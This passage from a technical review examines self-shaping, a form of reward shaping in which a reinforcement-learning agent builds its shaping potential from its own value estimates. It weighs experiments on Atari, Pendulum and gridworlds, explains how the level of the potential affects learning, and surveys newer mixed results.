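Self-shaping changes several things at once, so a fair test would give the unshaped agent the same changes one at a time. Adamczyk and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every η, and their appendix has no control with a retuned learning rate or reward scale. For state values, self-shaping with η = 2 amounts to tripling the learning rate and dividing all rewards by three, so that control is the most important missing comparison.

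A higher learning rate alone is probably not the explanation. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) tested three learning rates for DQN on 15 Atari games, and 0.0001 did better than both 0.00005 and the default of 0.00025. Adamczyk and colleagues used 0.0001 throughout, so their baseline had a reasonable rate, and a higher one might well have made it worse. The Adam optimiser would also have cancelled much of the factor of three.

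The reward scale is still a possible explanation. The agents clipped every game reward to −1, 0 or 1, and with η = 2 the network learns values as if these rewards were a third as large. Testing an unshaped agent with rewards of −1/3, 0 and 1/3 would show how much the scale matters.

Any faster learning might also come from the online network's newer estimate of the next state's value, which enters the learning target. This could be tested with an unshaped DQN that takes two thirds of the next state's value from the online network and one third from the target network. The shaped agent would then differ from this DQN only in the extra widening of action gaps, which advantage learning provides without shaping.

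### Pendulum and walking robots

Adamczyk and colleagues also tested self-shaping with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns a policy network and a value network. The task was Pendulum, in which the agent applies a torque to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. They trained each agent for 20,000 steps, with γ = 0.98 and 20 runs per setting. Self-shaping improved on the unshaped agent over a wide range of positive η, but η = −0.5 made learning worse.

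This result is based on more runs than the result for any single Atari game, and the gain doesn't depend on one particular value of η. But Pendulum penalises the agent at every step for being away from the upright position, so the unshaped agent already gets frequent feedback. The experiment therefore can't show whether self-shaping helps when rewards are rare.

The gain didn't clearly carry over to harder movement tasks. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best η gave a slightly higher score, possibly within the margin of error. On Humanoid, no η the researchers tried gave a statistically significant improvement, though they suggest further tuning might help.

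### Before the first reward

If all estimates start at zero, the potential, shaping rewards and learning targets all stay at zero until the agent finds a reward. Given the same random numbers, a self-shaped agent that stores its estimates in a table would make the same moves as an unshaped one until then. Self-shaping can therefore only speed up learning after the first reward.

In many sparse-reward tasks, whether an agent learns at all depends on how long it takes to get its first reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes this pattern in its simulated robot tasks. Agents trained without shaping soon learned a good policy if they reached the goal by chance, but in many other runs the agent never reached the goal and made no progress throughout training.

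An untrained neural network's value estimates aren't exactly zero, so a self-shaped DQN gets some shaping rewards at the start, but they contain no information about the task. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, Müller and Kudenko found that untrained networks mostly gave values between −1 and 1. With η = 2, the potential would mostly range from −2 to 2, with its peaks in arbitrary places. As long as the environment gives no rewards, training should flatten these peaks.

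Even an arbitrary potential might help by making the agent move around more. In one robot-arm experiment, the researchers reversed every label used to train the potential, so that it favoured states further from the goal. Over 20 runs, these agents tended to do worse than unshaped ones at first but better later. The researchers suggest shaping made exploration more efficient. However, the unshaped agents had a replay buffer five times as large, which may explain part of the difference.

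Optimistic initial values are a more reliable way to explore without rewards. Suppose every entry starts at 1 in the small task with states A and B and γ = 0.9. Without shaping, staying at A has a target of 0.9, which lowers the value of staying, so the agent next tries the move to B, which is still valued at 1.

Self-shaping strengthens this effect. With η = 1, the target for staying at A is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, a drop of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the agent has tried both actions at A and lowered their estimates to 0.8 while the estimates at B are still 1, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1 for moving to B and 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 for staying. The potential is now higher at the less explored state, but only because the optimistic estimates are already higher there. Optimism is harder to maintain with networks, because lowering the estimate for one action can also lower the estimates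 for actions the agent hasn't tried.

In tasks that give a negative reward at every step, such as Mountain Car, a starting value of zero is already optimistic. The flat potential is therefore mainly a problem in tasks where all rewards are zero until the agent succeeds.

### Why the level of the potential matters

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes neither the order of the states nor the best policy. It can still decide whether the agent learns in a reasonable time, as Müller and Kudenko show. At the start, every entry in the agent's table has the same value, Q_init. The target for a first step with shaped reward R' is R' + γQ_init, so the estimate for that step rises only if

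R' > (1 − γ) Q_init

For shaping to guide the agent, a step should raise its action's estimated value if it leads to a state with a higher potential, and not otherwise. Suppose γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 1. A step must then earn more than (1 − γ)Q_init = 0.05 to raise the estimate. If a step in the right direction earns only 0.03, the estimate falls, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried.

Shifting the potential by a constant can fix this. Adding c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for ordinary steps by −(1 − γ)c. With c = −1, each step earns 0.05 more, so the good step now earns 0.08. In general, if the task gives a reward of r on every ordinary step, the shift that removes the mismatch is

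c = r/(1 − γ) − Q_init

The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode. Because the terminal potential must stay at zero, the shift changes the last step's reward by −c instead of −(1 − γ)c. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 0, c is −20, so every move that ends the episode gets an extra reward of 20, whether or not it reaches the goal.

Müller and Kudenko first tested this with Q-learning on a grid, using starting values of −1, 0 and 1. The potential came from the true distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps if the shift matched the starting value. With any other shift they tried, even one that was off by only 0.05 per step, the agent didn't improve at all.

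When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift again worked best, but some of the five runs converged quickly and others never converged. The researchers had set the potential to zero when an episode reached its limit of 250 steps, so the agent got the large final bonus there too. In the failed runs, it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

They then trained DQN agents on two control tasks, with ten runs per setting:

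| Task | Reward per step | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | +1 | Higher when the pole is closer to upright | Faster learning than without shaping if the shift left step rewards unchanged or lowered them; scores near zero if it raised them |
| Mountain Car: rock a car out of a valley | −1 | Higher at greater speed | Reliable success only with no shift or with one that added 1 per step, which did best |

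The failures in Cart Pole come from a large bonus for dropping the pole. With γ = 0.99, a shift that adds 1 to each ordinary step adds 100 to the step on which the pole falls. The total discounted shaping reward is the same no matter when the pole falls, but a new agent's estimates are near zero and don't yet include the bonus it would collect later. Dropping the pole at once therefore looks far better to the agent than keeping it up. In Mountain Car, the same bonus comes when the car reaches the goal.

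### A level that drifts during training

A designer can choose the shift once for a fixed potential. When the agent revises its potential, the potential's overall level can change before the Q-values adjust. Müller and Kudenko warn that the existing Q-values may then be too high or too low to make good use of the new potential, and they leave this problem to future work.

With self-shaping, the potential and the estimates rise together, which avoids the simplest form of the mismatch. Suppose all actions in a state have the estimate v, and the agent takes a step without reward to a state with value v + δ. The self-shaped target is above v if

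γ(1+η)(v + δ) − ηv > v

Moving ηv to the right gives both sides a factor of 1+η, which cancels to leave γ(v + δ) > v. This is the same condition as in ordinary Q-learning, for any level v and any positive η. The level no longer needs separate tuning, but shaping also doesn't make this first step look any better.

Potentials from a coarse model or from past episodes have no such link to the fine learner's estimates. Raising the potential uniformly has the same effect as suddenly making those estimates optimistic. Suppose the agent has learned the small task without shaping, and its estimates at B are 1 for going to the goal and 0.81 for going back to A. The potentials of A and B then rise from 0 to 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, the next move to the goal lowers the estimate for that move to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The estimate for going back to A is still 0.81, so the agent tries that on its next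 visit to B, although the relative merits of A and B haven't changed.

A uniform fall in potential does the opposite, making whatever the agent tries look better than before, especially moves that end the episode. With γ = 0.99, a fall of 5 adds only 0.05 to the shaped reward for an ordinary step but 5 to the reward for a final step, so an agent may briefly prefer actions that end the episode in failure. Subtracting the starting state's potential from that of every non-terminal state would keep the starting state's potential at zero, but none of these experiments tested this.

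### Newer results are mixed

No independent group appears to have repeated the Atari experiment. Several newer studies of related potentials suggest that a gain in one setting may not carry over to another.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross small grids while seeing only the area around them. They fixed their main comparisons and tests before running the experiments. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the shortest route around obstacles. Each figure is the average final success rate over ten runs:

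| Task | View | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with one opening | 7×7 cells | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Wall with one opening | 5×5 cells | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Lava with one opening | 7×7 cells | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Lava with one opening | 5×5 cells | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The shortest-route potential helped in the lava task, where unshaped agents often failed to find the opening. With the wall and the smaller view, 3 of 10 agents with this potential never learned, while all the unshaped agents did. The researchers suspected that the level of the potential was the cause, because it gave the agent a small reward even for standing still. They raised it by 1, which turned that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned. So a constant shift doesn't always fix the problem, at least for PPO with a limited view.

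Shaping may not help even when the potential is the exact optimal value function, V*. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this with PPO in a trading game with a known solution. Over five matched pairs of runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Shaping also increased the variation in the reward per step by about 75%. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, and shaping may add less to PPO because PPO already subtracts a learned value as its baseline. Still, an agent that shapes from its own estimates can at best approach the potential that this experiment supplied from the start.

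In *RECREG* (2026), an automatically generated potential made learning less stable in a gridworld with safety rules. One algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy, and another on a policy that was safe but earned no reward. That potential came from a formal description of the task, so the failure isn't direct evidence against self-shaping.

The potential in *Yahtzee* (Pape, 2026) is the closest of these to a value estimate. Pape trained an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, to play the dice game. Players get a 35-point bonus if they score at least 63 points in the upper half of the scorecard. Pape added an output that predicts the final upper-half score and used this prediction as the potential.

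The shaped agent learned to earn the bonus sooner, but with very strong shaping it neglected the rest of the scorecard, including the 50 points for five matching dice. Pape suggests that the changing potential may have broken the policy-invariance guarantee. The potential's scale may matter more. The published formula multiplies a predicted score of up to 63 by 35, giving a potential of up to 2,205 before the shaping strength reduces it, while an optimal player averages about 255 points per game. The gain is uncertain because Pape typically ran each setting only once, and learning to predict the upper-half score may have improved the shared network even without shaping.
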